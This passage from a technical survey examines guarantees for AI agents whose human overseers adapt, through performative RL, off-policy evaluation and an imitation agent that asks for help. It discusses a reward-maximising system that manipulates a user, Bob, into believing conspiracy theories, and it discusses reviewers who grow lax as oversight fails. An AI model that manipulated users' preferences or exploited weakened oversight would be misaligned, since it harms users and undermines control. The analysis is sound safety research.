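When the agent is quick in half the weeks, quick and thorough weeks both earn 60 points, so retraining gives no reason to change that fraction. But the engineers could deploy agents that are quick in 40% and 60% of weeks and let the reviewer adapt to each. These would earn an average of 65.6 and 53.6 points a week, respectively, which shows that being thorough more often is better.

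Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into an algorithm. It alters the current policy slightly in many random directions and measures each version's value in the environment that version produces. It then estimates the slope from the differences and changes the policy in the direction that increases value. With probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a policy within ε of the performatively optimal one.

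This is the kind of guarantee engineers want, but it needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ evaluations. For ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 evaluations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If a reviewer takes a week to adapt to each version, the evaluations would take about 190 years.

The conditions are also strict. The overseer's response must be smooth, and so must its rate of change. Every policy must visit every state often enough. The value includes a bonus for acting randomly, weighted by λ, and this bonus must outweigh the effect of the overseer's adaptation. Otherwise the optimization may end at a policy that is only locally optimal.

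Raising λ doesn't always help, because the size of the bonus depends on how the overseer responds. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and fixed rewards, no value of λ meets the condition unless ε_p, which here measures sensitivity to the action probabilities, is below about 0.00024. The reviewer's chance of accepting a given change could then vary by only about 0.03 percentage points across all policies. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in Chen and Huang's simulation the algorithm reached a higher value than retraining, with and without the bonus.

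### Local and global stability

Smoothness is hard to check, and a person may respond abruptly, for example by withdrawing all trust after a certain number of failures. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) studies which guarantees remain without assuming smoothness. The agent may now use a mixture of policies, drawing one at random for each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn.

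A mixture's stability gap measures how much a single alternative policy π′ would gain if the overseer kept responding to the mixture's own policies:

gap = 1/(1 − γ) · max over π′ of E[ Σₛ d(s) · A(s, π′) ].

A(s, π′) is the gain from letting π′ choose once in state s and then returning to the deployed policy. The average E is over the mixture. For global stability, d(s) is the share of time that π′ would spend in state s, and for local stability, it is the share that the deployed policy spends there. If a single policy has a local gap of zero, then to a first approximation no small change improves it in its present environment.

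Local stability needs no assumption about the overseer. After each deployment, a method called Hedge multiplies the probability of action a in state s by e^(η·d(s)·Q(s, a)) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where Q is the expected total reward after the action and η sets the step size. On average, Hedge does nearly as well in each state as the best fixed choice in hindsight. This holds for any sequence of rewards, even one an opponent picks, so it doesn't matter how the overseer reacts. Adding up the shortfalls over the states gives the local gap. With ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9, the gap is at most 186/√T after T deployments. Reducing it to 0.1 could take about 3.5 million deployments.

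The argument fails for global stability because the weights then depend on where π′ would go, and an overseer who changes the transition probabilities also changes those weights. Mandal shows the difference with a "survival chain". Suppose a change earns a reward only if it passes 16 checks in a row, and at each check the agent can favour either speed or readability. One choice always passes, and the other fails 5% of the time. The reviewer decides which choice is safe, and always picks the rule that is worse for the deployed agent.

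An agent that chooses evenly passes each check 97.5% of the time, and passes all 16 with probability 0.667. Suppose slight differences between its policies lead the reviewer to use each rule half the time. Changing the choice at one check then gains nothing, because either option passes 97.5% of the time on average. But an agent that favoured speed at every check would always pass all 16 under one rule and would pass them with probability 0.440 under the other, for an average of 0.720. If the agent made that switch, the reviewer would adopt the rule against speed. Mandal proves that no mixture removes the global gap. With γ = 0.9, the gap in this example is about 0.1, where values range from 0 to 10.

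### The size of the error floor

To limit the global gap, Mandal assumes that the overseer's adaptation has a bounded range. For every policy, state and action, the transition probabilities differ from fixed reference values by at most ε_P, adding up the differences over all next states. Within that range, the response can be as abrupt as the overseer likes. A version of Hedge without the weights d(s) then brings the global gap down to at most

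γ·ε_P / (1 − γ)³,

plus a term that vanishes as the number of deployments grows. For γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.05, this floor is 45. The bound is vacuous, since no gap can exceed 10.

The paper also gives a lower bound of order γ·ε_P/(1 − γ), which is about 0.45 for the same numbers, or 0.056 with the constant from the proof. The theorem applies only when data are scarce, although the paper describes the bound as unavoidable. In the proof, one of K actions succeeds more often than the rest as long as the agent chooses it less than half the time, and less often otherwise. The agent doesn't know which action this is. With K = 20, the bound holds for up to 333 recorded runs. With enough data to identify the action, the agent can bring the gap close to zero by mixing policies that choose it just under half the time with policies that choose it exactly half the time.

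The survival chain gives the floor that no amount of data removes. This floor is 0.1 at ε_P = 0.05, and for smaller ε_P it shrinks roughly with the square of ε_P. That leaves a wide range between 0.1 and the vacuous upper bound. Even a gap of zero would not guarantee a good value, because the quick agent is perfectly stable.

### A guarantee on value from a limit on adaptation

A bounded range supports a more direct guarantee when the overseer is a gate and the reward function is fixed. Mandal proves that changing the transition probabilities by ε_P changes the shares of time spent in the various states by at most γ·ε_P/(1 − γ), adding up gains and losses. Half of this total is time moved from one state to another. For rewards between 0 and 1, it follows that every policy satisfies

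| V(π; π) − V_ref(π) | ≤ γ·ε_P / (2(1 − γ)²),

where V_ref is the value under the reference probabilities. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2.25. The policy that looks best under the reference probabilities is then within 4.5 of the performatively optimal one, without any retraining.

Engineers can take the probabilities under their current policy as the reference, add sampling error, and widen each interval in the interval MDP by the most that the overseer could adapt. If they have observed a catch rate of 90% on 1,000 faults and believe no new policy could lower it by more than 12 points, then in the worst case the overseer would miss about 26 of 100 faulty changes. The general formula would give a vacuous bound for a 12-point shift because it allows every transition to move in the worst direction at every step.

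The 12 points, like a drift budget, have to come from data outside the log, such as similar reviewers' responses to very different agents.

### Overseers who remember earlier policies

So far the overseer's response has depended only on the current policy, but people usually take time to adjust. Suppose the engineers replace the thorough agent with the quick one, and each week the reviewer's acceptance rate moves halfway to its final level of 20%. It falls from 100% to 60% in the first week, 40% in the second and 30% in the third. Engineers who treated the first week as typical would expect 60 points a week, three times the long-run figure. The rate takes seven weeks to come within one percentage point of its final level.

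In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) model an environment that depends on both the deployed policy and the previous environment. They give conditions under which several kinds of retraining converge. Their own method combines data from several deployments, which suits overseers whose responses depend strongly on their earlier ones.

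Older data can help here because they show the direction of the adjustment. If the engineers knew that the reviewer closes half the gap to the final rate each week, then after one week they could calculate the final rate as 2 × 60% − 100% = 20%. This calculation doubles any sampling error in the 60%, and it fails if trust recovers more slowly than it falls.

The previous environment is the only memory in this framework. It would treat two reviewers who accept the same changes today as identical, even if one of them remembers a serious failure from last year and would react more sharply to the next one.

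Mandal's 2026 guarantees require engineers to collect fresh data from the environment that each deployed policy produces, and the paper leaves gradual adjustment as an open problem. The paper also excludes environments that respond to a mixture of policies as a whole. A human reviewer who meets a different policy each day might well respond this way, by forming a single opinion of "the agent" and applying it to every policy.

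### When the policy changes what the overseer wants

A policy can also change the overseer's preferences, which raises a different problem when the overseer supplies the reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes this problem with a dynamic-reward MDP. The person has a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function gives the joint probability of the next state and the next θ.

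Adding θ to the state makes the process Markovian but doesn't settle which reward function to use, because different values of θ can give the same run different total rewards. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. He initially rates each showing at −100, but after the first one he believes the theories and rates each showing at +100. If the system shows them at all ten steps of a run, its total reward is −1,000 under Bob's initial preferences and +1,000 under his later ones.

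| Preferences that count | Formula | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial ones | Σ R_θ₀ | −1,000 |
| Bob's at each moment | Σ R_θₜ | 800 |
| Bob's final ones | Σ R_θ_H | 1,000 |

Converting Bob is the best policy in any run of more than two steps if policies are judged by his preferences at each moment, and even in a run of one step if they are judged by his final preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can change permanently from one set of preferences to another. A system that maximises reward, as judged by the person's preferences at each moment, will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it. Short-sighted systems aren't safe either, since clickbait brings reward immediately and reduces trust only later.

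Using the initial preferences removes the direct reward for converting Bob. But if he starts as a believer, it favours keeping him one, even if he later changes his mind. It can also push people into lives they dislike. In another example, a man most wants to be a poet, so the system encourages him to become one, even though he will rate every step at −10 once he is a poet.

Many developers have made this choice without stating it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to using preferences at each moment. They liken the usual training of chatbots on human ratings to using final preferences, because raters judge an answer after it may have persuaded them.

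A PAC guarantee can accompany any of these standards, but its meaning depends on the standard. To measure preferences at each moment, engineers can run the policy with a random sample of people, add up the grades and apply Hoeffding's inequality. In Bob's case they would get a narrow, correct interval around 800, which would certify that the system had succeeded in changing him. Final preferences are as easy to measure, since each person grades the whole run once, at the end.

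Performative optimality can also favour manipulation when the overseer's own grades are the reward. Showing Bob nothing and always showing him conspiracy theories are both stable policies, because each suits the preferences Bob develops under it. If the reward is Bob's current rating, the performatively optimal policy is to convert him to conspiracy theories. With a gate and a fixed reward, however, accounting for the policy's own effect protects engineers from a bad stable policy.

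A guarantee about a person's initial preferences requires grades that reflect the person as they were before deployment. Engineers can fit a reward function in advance and include its error in the bound, but later grades from the same person may come from a different function. Engineers could instead show records of the runs to people who have never used the system, if they can justify treating those people's preferences as similar to the person's initial ones. Carroll and colleagues also consider the preferences a person would have developed without the system. A randomly chosen control group could supply graders for these.

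Engineers still can't tell from this which standard is right. Even when Carroll and colleagues assume that they already know every reward function and how preferences change, all eight objectives in their paper either allow undesirable influence or can make the system too cautious to be useful. Engineers can at least report a bound for each of the three standards, which makes each interval only 14% wider.

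Under the most cautious objective, the policy must score at least as high as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could reach. A PAC version would compare the policy's lower bound with inaction's upper bound under each set. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. For real people, the engineers would also need grades based on preferences that perhaps nobody holds yet.

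## Guarantees from testing a fixed policy in whole episodes

Engineers can avoid modelling the overseer by running the policy they intend to deploy and scoring each episode. Each observation is a whole episode, such as one coding session with one reviewer. Suppose a session scores 1 if no fault gets into the program and 0 otherwise.

The score can depend on everything that happens in the session, including the reviewer's mood, the order of the changes and the reviewer's reaction to the agent's style. Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the scores be independent, come from one distribution and stay between 0 and 1. If each session has a different, randomly chosen reviewer, the average score over n sessions is within ε of the policy's true value with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

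n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At 95% confidence, 185 sessions are enough for ±0.1 and 18,445 for ±0.01. These numbers hold even if the reviewer remembers the whole session, tires during it or adapts to the agent.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) treat robot tests the same way in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They report that most studies use only 20 to 40 trials, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives margins of 30 to 21 percentage points. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that even a 1,000-step episode counts as one trial, so longer episodes don't narrow these margins. It estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reduces the number of trials by up to 70% with a test that engineers can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Grading partial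 progress, instead of only success or failure, also distinguishes policies sooner.

A learned model of the overseer can still be useful here, even if it is wrong. Badithela and colleagues pair each real trial with a simulated one and run many more simulations. Their estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − paired simulated score).

Suppose a Markovian model of the reviewer gives an average score of 0.80 over 10,000 simulated sessions, and real sessions score 0.15 lower on average than their simulated counterparts. Subtracting this difference gives an estimate of 0.65 and corrects the model's bias, so the confidence interval remains valid. The interval is narrower than one from the real trials alone if the simulated scores predict the real ones well. In the robot experiments, this method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25%.

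### What the bound assumes

The engineers must fix the policy before the test. Suppose they test 1,000 policies in 185 sessions each, and every policy has a true success rate of 50%. The highest-scoring policy will score about 62% by luck. With 530 sessions per policy, the union bound keeps all 1,000 estimates within 0.1 of the true rates at once, but that takes 530,000 sessions. Choosing a policy from a first round of tests and then running it in 185 fresh sessions takes fewer sessions. This gives a guarantee for the chosen policy's success rate, but doesn't guarantee that the policy is close to the best.

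The reviewers in the test must also come from the population that will supervise the deployed agent. If 10% of the deployed agent's reviewers are of a kind the test left out, the true value can differ by up to another 0.1. Working conditions and session length matter too. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, people refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so a test with short sessions would have overestimated their vigilance.

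Finally, the score must measure what the engineers care about, which the reviewer's own grade may not do.

### When one overseer serves in many episodes

Finding 185 sessions is easier than finding 185 reviewers. Suppose 20 reviewers each work 50 sessions. Half of all reviewers are careful and let no fault through in 90% of their sessions, while the other half let no fault through in 50% of theirs, so the true average is 70%. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all 1,000 sessions gives a margin of 4.3 points, but the interval misses the true average about a third of the time, because a group of 20 reviewers can easily include 13 or 14 careful ones.

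Engineers can safely average each reviewer's scores and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 20 averages. The margin is then 30 points, and reducing it to 10 takes 185 reviewers, however many sessions each one works. The guarantee holds for any dependence between sessions with the same reviewer, but different reviewers must be independent. If colleagues discuss the agent, engineers should treat each team as one observation.

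Clustered standard errors are less conservative. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for tests of language models that ask several related questions. Applied to reviewers, the formula is

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄),

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all pairs of different sessions i and j with the same reviewer c. If a reviewer's sessions all turn out alike, each reviewer counts as a single observation. In Miller's real examples, the clustered error was up to three times the ordinary one. For the 20 reviewers, it is about 4.7 points instead of 1.4, and doubling the number of sessions per reviewer only reduces it to 4.6.

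This formula needs many overseers to be reliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such intervals fail on small samples and that a Bayesian model of the groups does better. A few very active people can also dominate a large data set. *The Convention Gap* (2026) compares how often people failed when playing with two different AI partners. Two of the 182 participants accounted for 73% of the variance in the difference between the two failure rates, and the effective number of participants was 2.9. Giving every overseer equal weight would prevent this.

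Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that whether engineers need to group the data depends on how they collected it. If the 20 reviewers are the company's whole review team and will also supervise the deployed agent, the engineers don't have to generalise to other people. They still have to allow for what each reviewer carries over from one session to the next.

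### Overseers who are getting used to the agent

A reviewer's first session with an agent may go differently from the fiftieth. Averaging the results of each reviewer's first 50 sessions gives a valid guarantee for that average, but not for the next 50 sessions. To cover a year of use, the engineers would have to treat the whole year as one episode.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, study people who receive an algorithm's recommendation and make the final decision. Of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour from repeated exposure. In a common design, researchers randomise, case by case, whether the person sees the recommendation. Suppose constant use makes a person 20 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation, whether right or wrong. If the trial shows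 recommendations in half the cases, the person gets only half as used to them, and acceptance rises by 10 points. For an algorithm that is right 90% of the time, by Wang and Baiocchi's formula, the resulting error in the estimated effect on accuracy is 8 points in a long trial, however many people take part.

They propose randomising people instead of cases. Some always get the algorithm, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered times. The same design could test a replacement for a coding agent. Suppose the catch rates in week 8 are as follows:

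| Reviewers | Catch rate in week 8 |
|---|---|
| Still working with the old agent | 85% |
| Starting with the new agent that week | 80% |
| Working with the new agent since week 1 | 60% |

Switching agents immediately lowers the reviewers' catch rate by 5 points, and getting used to the new agent lowers it by another 20. If the reviewers with the old agent caught 90% in week 1, their 5-point decline can't be due to the new agent and may be drift.

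The design is less precise because each comparison uses only some of the people. In simulations of growing over-reliance, it needed at least 175 people to estimate the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when habituation was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. It also can't show what happens after the last week of the trial.

### Weighting old logs

Testing a new policy exposes people to it before anyone knows how well it works. Off-policy evaluation avoids this by estimating the new policy's value from episodes recorded under an old one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is easier than finding the best policy because the logs need to cover only what the new policy would do.

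Let h_t be everything that has happened before the agent's action a_t, and let o_t be what follows, including the overseer's response. Under policy π, an episode τ has probability

Pr_π(τ) = Πₜ π(a_t | h_t) · P(o_t | h_t, a_t).

The overseer's part, P, may depend on the whole history. But if it is the same under both policies, it cancels when the engineers divide the episode's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one:

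w(τ) = Pr_new(τ) / Pr_old(τ) = Πₜ π_new(a_t | h_t) / π_old(a_t | h_t).

This ratio is the episode's importance weight. The engineers multiply each logged score Y by its weight and take the average. The expected result is

Σ Pr_old(τ) · w(τ) · Y(τ) = Σ Pr_new(τ) · Y(τ),

which is the value of the new policy. They need to know only the probabilities with which the two policies choose actions, and software can record these. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that the method makes no use of states, so it also works when part of the state is hidden.

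Suppose a session consists of two changes, and the old agent makes each one a bold rewrite or a careful edit with equal probability. The new agent chooses a bold rewrite 80% of the time. The reviewer tolerates one bold rewrite but not two, so a session scores 0 with two rewrites, 1 with one of each and 0.5 with two careful edits. The old agent averages 0.625. The weights are 2.56 for two rewrites, 0.64 for one of each in either order and 0.16 for two edits, so the weighted average is

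(2.56 × 0 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.34.

This is exactly what the new agent would earn with this reviewer, and the engineers didn't have to model the reviewer's memory.

The old policy must have some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) warns that when logs cover the new policy's behaviour poorly, collecting more logs under the old policy may not make the estimate converge. The old policy's choices must also not depend on unrecorded facts that affect the outcome, a standard assumption that *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists as "unconfoundedness". This assumption fails if, for example, an engineer switches the old agent to careful edits whenever the reviewer looks irritated, but the log doesn't record the irritation.

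### Why long episodes are a problem

The weight is a product with one factor per step, so its variance can grow exponentially. For the agent that makes bold rewrites 80% of the time, the average squared weight is multiplied at each step by 0.8²/0.5 + 0.2²/0.5 = 1.36. The table compares three new agents with the old one.

| Share of bold rewrites | Variance of the weight, 10 steps | Variance of the weight, 50 steps |
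|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 21 | 4.8 million |
| 100% | 1,023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

Old logs are therefore most useful for short episodes or small changes in policy.

The problem may not show up in the data. In 50 steps, the 80% agent makes 40 bold rewrites on average, but the old agent makes 40 or more only about once in 84,000 sessions. A log of 10,000 sessions probably contains no such session, so the estimated value and variance will usually both be too low. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the true variance rises from 73,000 at 32 steps to 5.8 billion at 64, while the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes falls.

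Hoeffding's inequality is still valid for weighted scores, but its margin is proportional to the largest possible weight. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) give an example in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, using a 20-step control problem with 100,000 recorded episodes. The average weighted score was 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but scores above a billion were possible. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5.8 million on the policy's value at 95% confidence, although no value can be below zero.

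Thomas and colleagues get a better lower bound by reducing every weighted score above a limit c to c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true value. With probability at least 1 − δ,

V ≥ Ȳ − √(2S² ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ and S² are the mean and variance of the capped scores. They use a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound. In the control problem, the best c was around 100 and the bound was 0.154, close to the average of 0.191.

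Capping doesn't solve the problem with long episodes. Suppose the 80% agent would get a score of 1 in every 50-step session. With c = 100, the average capped score is about 0.16, so the engineers could not prove a higher value even with unlimited data. A larger c would raise this limit, but they would need more data.

Engineers can also combine the weights with a model's predictions. If the action probabilities are known, the estimate stays unbiased even when the model is wrong, so engineers can safely use a Markovian model of the overseer to reduce the variance. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applies Hoeffding's inequality to such estimates but reports that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice. Researchers therefore use normal approximations, which give up the finite-sample guarantee.

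### What the Markov assumption saves

*Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) derives the smallest mean squared error that an estimator can achieve in large samples, with and without the Markov assumption. This error grows at most polynomially with episode length under the assumption. Without it, the error generally grows exponentially as long as the two policies keep choosing differently, so the exponential growth isn't just a weakness of importance weighting.

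Suppose each session ends with a verdict of 1 or 0 that is in fact a coin flip, whatever the agent did. The engineers want to estimate the 80% agent's value from the old agent's logs with a standard error of 5 points. If they can assume that only the last change affects the verdict, their formula requires about 136 sessions of any length. If they must allow for any dependence on the past, it requires about 2,200 sessions of 10 steps or 475 million of 50 steps. Running the new agent instead takes 100 sessions in either case.

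Treating the entire history as the state doesn't help, because the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a history is the same importance weight as before. A known limit on the overseer's memory does help. If only the last ten changes can affect the verdict, 2,200 sessions are enough, however long each session is.

Much recent work either keeps the Markov assumption or adds other data. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies confidence intervals for MDPs and calls high-confidence off-policy evaluation "relatively underdeveloped". *PERRY* (2025) gives two ways to compute confidence intervals from a mix of real and synthetic data.

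*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) shows that logs can be almost useless even if they include frequent visits to every hidden state. In its example, an agent is in one of two corridors that look identical. The engineers don't know which corridor the agent enters if it starts by going straight ahead, and only a noisy reward at the end depends on the corridor. Gates along the way move the agent to a known corridor, which erases the evidence of where it started.

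The new policy never uses a gate. The old policy, whose choices depend on its own past actions, avoids every gate in only about one in 22,000 episodes of 24 steps. Jajoo proves that the number of logged episodes even the best estimator needs grows as (3/2)^H, where H is the number of steps. For 24 steps and a 90% chance of a correct answer, it needs 143,982 logged episodes, whereas seven fresh episodes of the new policy are enough.

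### When logs cannot help

Importance weighting accounts for reviewers who adapt to the recorded history. A reviewer who becomes suspicious after three bold rewrites will do so whichever agent made them. But the method fails if reviewers know which agent is running and treat it differently from the start. For example, if a release note describes the new agent as safer, reviewers may approve a change they would have checked had the old agent made it after the same history. P then depends on the policy and no longer cancels, and the old log contains no responses to the new agent.

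The engineers could still give a guarantee if they had outside evidence that knowing the agent's identity shifts each response probability by at most x. Over H steps, this changes the expected score by at most Hx. If x is one percentage point, the extra error is up to 0.1 for 10 steps and 0.5 for 50. The engineers also need outside evidence that limits drift, because old logs can't show changes that happened after the logging ended.

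Memory that lasts from one session to the next causes a similar problem, because the reviewers in the log formed their habits while working with the old agent. Weights for a single session correct only for the agent's actions in that session. To cover 50 sessions of 10 steps each, the engineers would have to multiply the ratios for all 500 steps, and for the 80% agent the variance of the weight would be about 10⁶⁷. They would learn more by running the new agent with a sample of reviewers for 50 sessions each.

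## Guarantees for agents that ask the overseer for help

The guarantees so far limit the error in a policy's estimated value. Engineers can instead build an agent that keeps many models of the overseer, imitates the overseer where the models agree, and asks for help where they don't. Its guarantee compares the agent with the overseer but doesn't predict how well either will perform.

Suppose a program takes over part of the code reviewer's job. It can approve a change, send it back or ask the reviewer to decide.

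### Acting only where the models agree

The most general result of this kind comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their agent starts with a list of models, which may be infinite. Each model π gives the probability of every action after every possible history, and it has a prior weight w(π). The weights add up to 1. Whenever the overseer makes a decision, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that decision, and then rescales:

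w(π | h) ∝ w(π) · Πₖ π(aₖ | hₖ).

The product covers only the overseer's own decisions, because the agent's decisions are no evidence of what the overseer would do.

The agent ranks the models from highest weight to lowest. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all models ranked above it. Suppose three models of the reviewer have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With α = 0.2, the agent keeps the second model, because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9, but drops the third, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1.

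For each action, the agent then uses the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks the overseer with the probability that is left over:

θ = 1 − Σₐ min π(a | h).

If the first model predicts approval with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.7, the program approves the change with probability 0.7, sends it back with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.2. With α = 0.05 it would keep the third model too. If that model predicts approval with probability 0.2, the chance of asking rises to 0.7.

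The minimum rule limits how far the agent can depart from the overseer. Suppose the first model is the true one, so the reviewer would send the change back 10% of the time. The program sends it back on its own 10% of the time, and the reviewer sends it back in a tenth of the cases where the program asks, which adds 2 percentage points, for a total of 12%. In general, as long as the agent keeps the true model, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the overseer decided.

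### The main theorems

Let w now stand for the prior weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent keeps this model at every step of an endless run with probability at least

1 − α/w.

The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true model's weight. This reciprocal starts at 1/w, where w is the model's initial weight, and never rises in expectation. By a standard inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α/w. This bound plays the same role as δ in a PAC guarantee.

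Their next theorem limits how often the agent asks. If |A| is the number of actions, then

E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

Since the sum stays finite however long the run lasts, the probability of asking must fall towards zero. But the agent may never stop asking completely. For example, a probability of t^(−0.4) at step t would satisfy a bound of this form, and the agent would still ask about 6,600 times in the first million steps.

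A third theorem concerns accuracy. While the agent keeps the true model, the total gap between its own action probabilities and the overseer's is at most θ. The cubes of these gaps therefore have nearly the same limit, divided by 1 − α/w. The agent comes to act as the overseer would while asking less and less often. Each result would be trivial alone, since an agent that always asked would match the overseer perfectly.

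### Why memory and drift are allowed

These theorems do not restrict how a model uses the history. One model on the list could assume that the reviewer's attention depends on whether any of the last 20 changes led to a caught fault. Another could assume that the reviewer gets slightly laxer after every hundred changes, since the number of steps can be read from the history's length. A model can also account for a hidden mood, because averaging over the possible moods gives a probability for each action after each history. Cohen and colleagues suggest a list of all programs that compute a policy in a limited time, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of length.

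But the true model must be on the list. This realizability assumption matters more here than in most of the earlier guarantees because an agent that has stopped asking cannot discover that its models are wrong. Suppose that in every model, the reviewer's standards are constant, and that the reviewer approves all upgrades of outside software for a year. The models' predictions converge, so the program hardly ever asks about upgrades. If a security incident then makes the reviewer start rejecting them, the program will keep approving them and see almost no evidence of the change.

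Drift is therefore harmless only if some model on the list describes how it happens. Engineers could add models in which the reviewer's standards change at a particular step, but the agent would then ask more questions. Suppose the list contains 1,000 equally weighted models. One correctly predicts that the reviewer will approve everything, and each of the others predicts a single rejection at a different step from 1 to 999. At each of these steps, one model disagrees with the rest, so the agent asks a question that eliminates only that model, and it needs 999 questions to eliminate all the wrong ones.

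### How many questions the agent may need

The true model in this example has a prior weight of 0.001. With two actions and α = 0.00001, the agent keeps it throughout with probability at least 0.99. But the bound on the summed cubes of the query probabilities is

2 × 10¹⁵ × 24,012 ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁹.

An agent that asked for help at every step would not exceed this bound until it had taken 4.8 × 10¹⁹ steps. At a billion steps a second, that would take about 1,500 years, so the bound is vacuous for any feasible run.

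A smaller α makes the agent less likely to drop the true model, but each tenfold reduction raises the bound a thousandfold. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but they can't offer general guidance on estimating w, which could be extremely small. If the shortest program that describes the reviewer is 1,000 bits long, w is around 10⁻³⁰¹ under their suggested prior.

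The paper argues informally that the agent could begin by asking many questions in a row. If each answer rules out about half of the competing models, ten answers raise the weight of the true model from 0.001 to about 0.5. With α = 0.005, the bound then falls to 9.6 × 10⁸, which is still about 2,600 years of work at 1,000 changes a day.

Some dependence on w is unavoidable without further assumptions. When Cohen presented the work online in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a case, similar to the one with 1,000 models, in which the number of questions must grow in proportion to 1/w. Cohen agreed and added that the proved bound was worse.

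In reply, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a method that needs fewer questions, for overseers who never act at random. It assumes that engineers can limit the combined weight of harmful models, which might predict well until a wrong prediction would do damage. If harmful models weigh at most 0.01 in total and the true model weighs at least 0.001, about 17 questions are enough, ignoring constants. Christiano accepted this argument but thought harmful models might outweigh the true one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and the number of questions grows with that factor.

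In practice the imitator may need to ask far fewer questions than the theorem allows. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses four features of a restaurant, such as whether it has a Michelin star, for three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million models of the travel agent. After 1,000 steps of one run, the models it still kept gave one combination of features probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44. The imitator used the lowest, 0.11, which was half the true value. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the travel agent about 487 questions per run on average, and no client left.

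With equal prior weights, the theorem's limit for this problem would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰. But the simulation may overstate how well the method works with people. Clients needed a recommendation in only three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help in about 4% of those steps. The true model was also on the list, and the simulated travel agent had no memory and didn't drift.

### When the overseer reacts to being asked less

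Two more theorems compare whole sequences of events with what would have happened if the overseer had made every decision. The KL divergence between the two, over t steps, is at most of order t^(2/3), so the divergence per step falls towards zero. The other theorem concerns a bad event that would have probability p within t steps under the overseer. Let s be the bound on the summed cubes. The probability that the event happens under the agent while it keeps the true model is at most

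t²s / [ ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)) ]³, where x = t²s/(27p).

This limit goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. For 1,000 steps and s = 4.8 × 10¹⁹, it is vacuous unless p is below about 10^(−158,000,000).

The limit on single actions is more useful for short runs. Since θ is at most 1, no sequence of ten decisions can be more than 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely under the agent as under the overseer. An event that could never happen under the overseer also can't happen under the agent while the agent keeps the true model. If the reviewer would never approve a change that deletes the customer database, the chance that the program ever approves one is at most α/w, or 1% in the example.

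These comparisons require what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that the overseer and the environment may react to which actions were taken, but not to whether the agent or the overseer chose them. A reviewer who grows lax because the program asks less often violates this condition. Suppose the reviewer would miss 10% of faults when deciding every case but misses 50% when the program handles most of them, and the program learns to imitate the lax reviewer. The chance of missing ten faults in a row is then about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 billion if the reviewer decided every case. The theorem would rule out such a large increase over ten decisions, but it doesn't apply to this reviewer.

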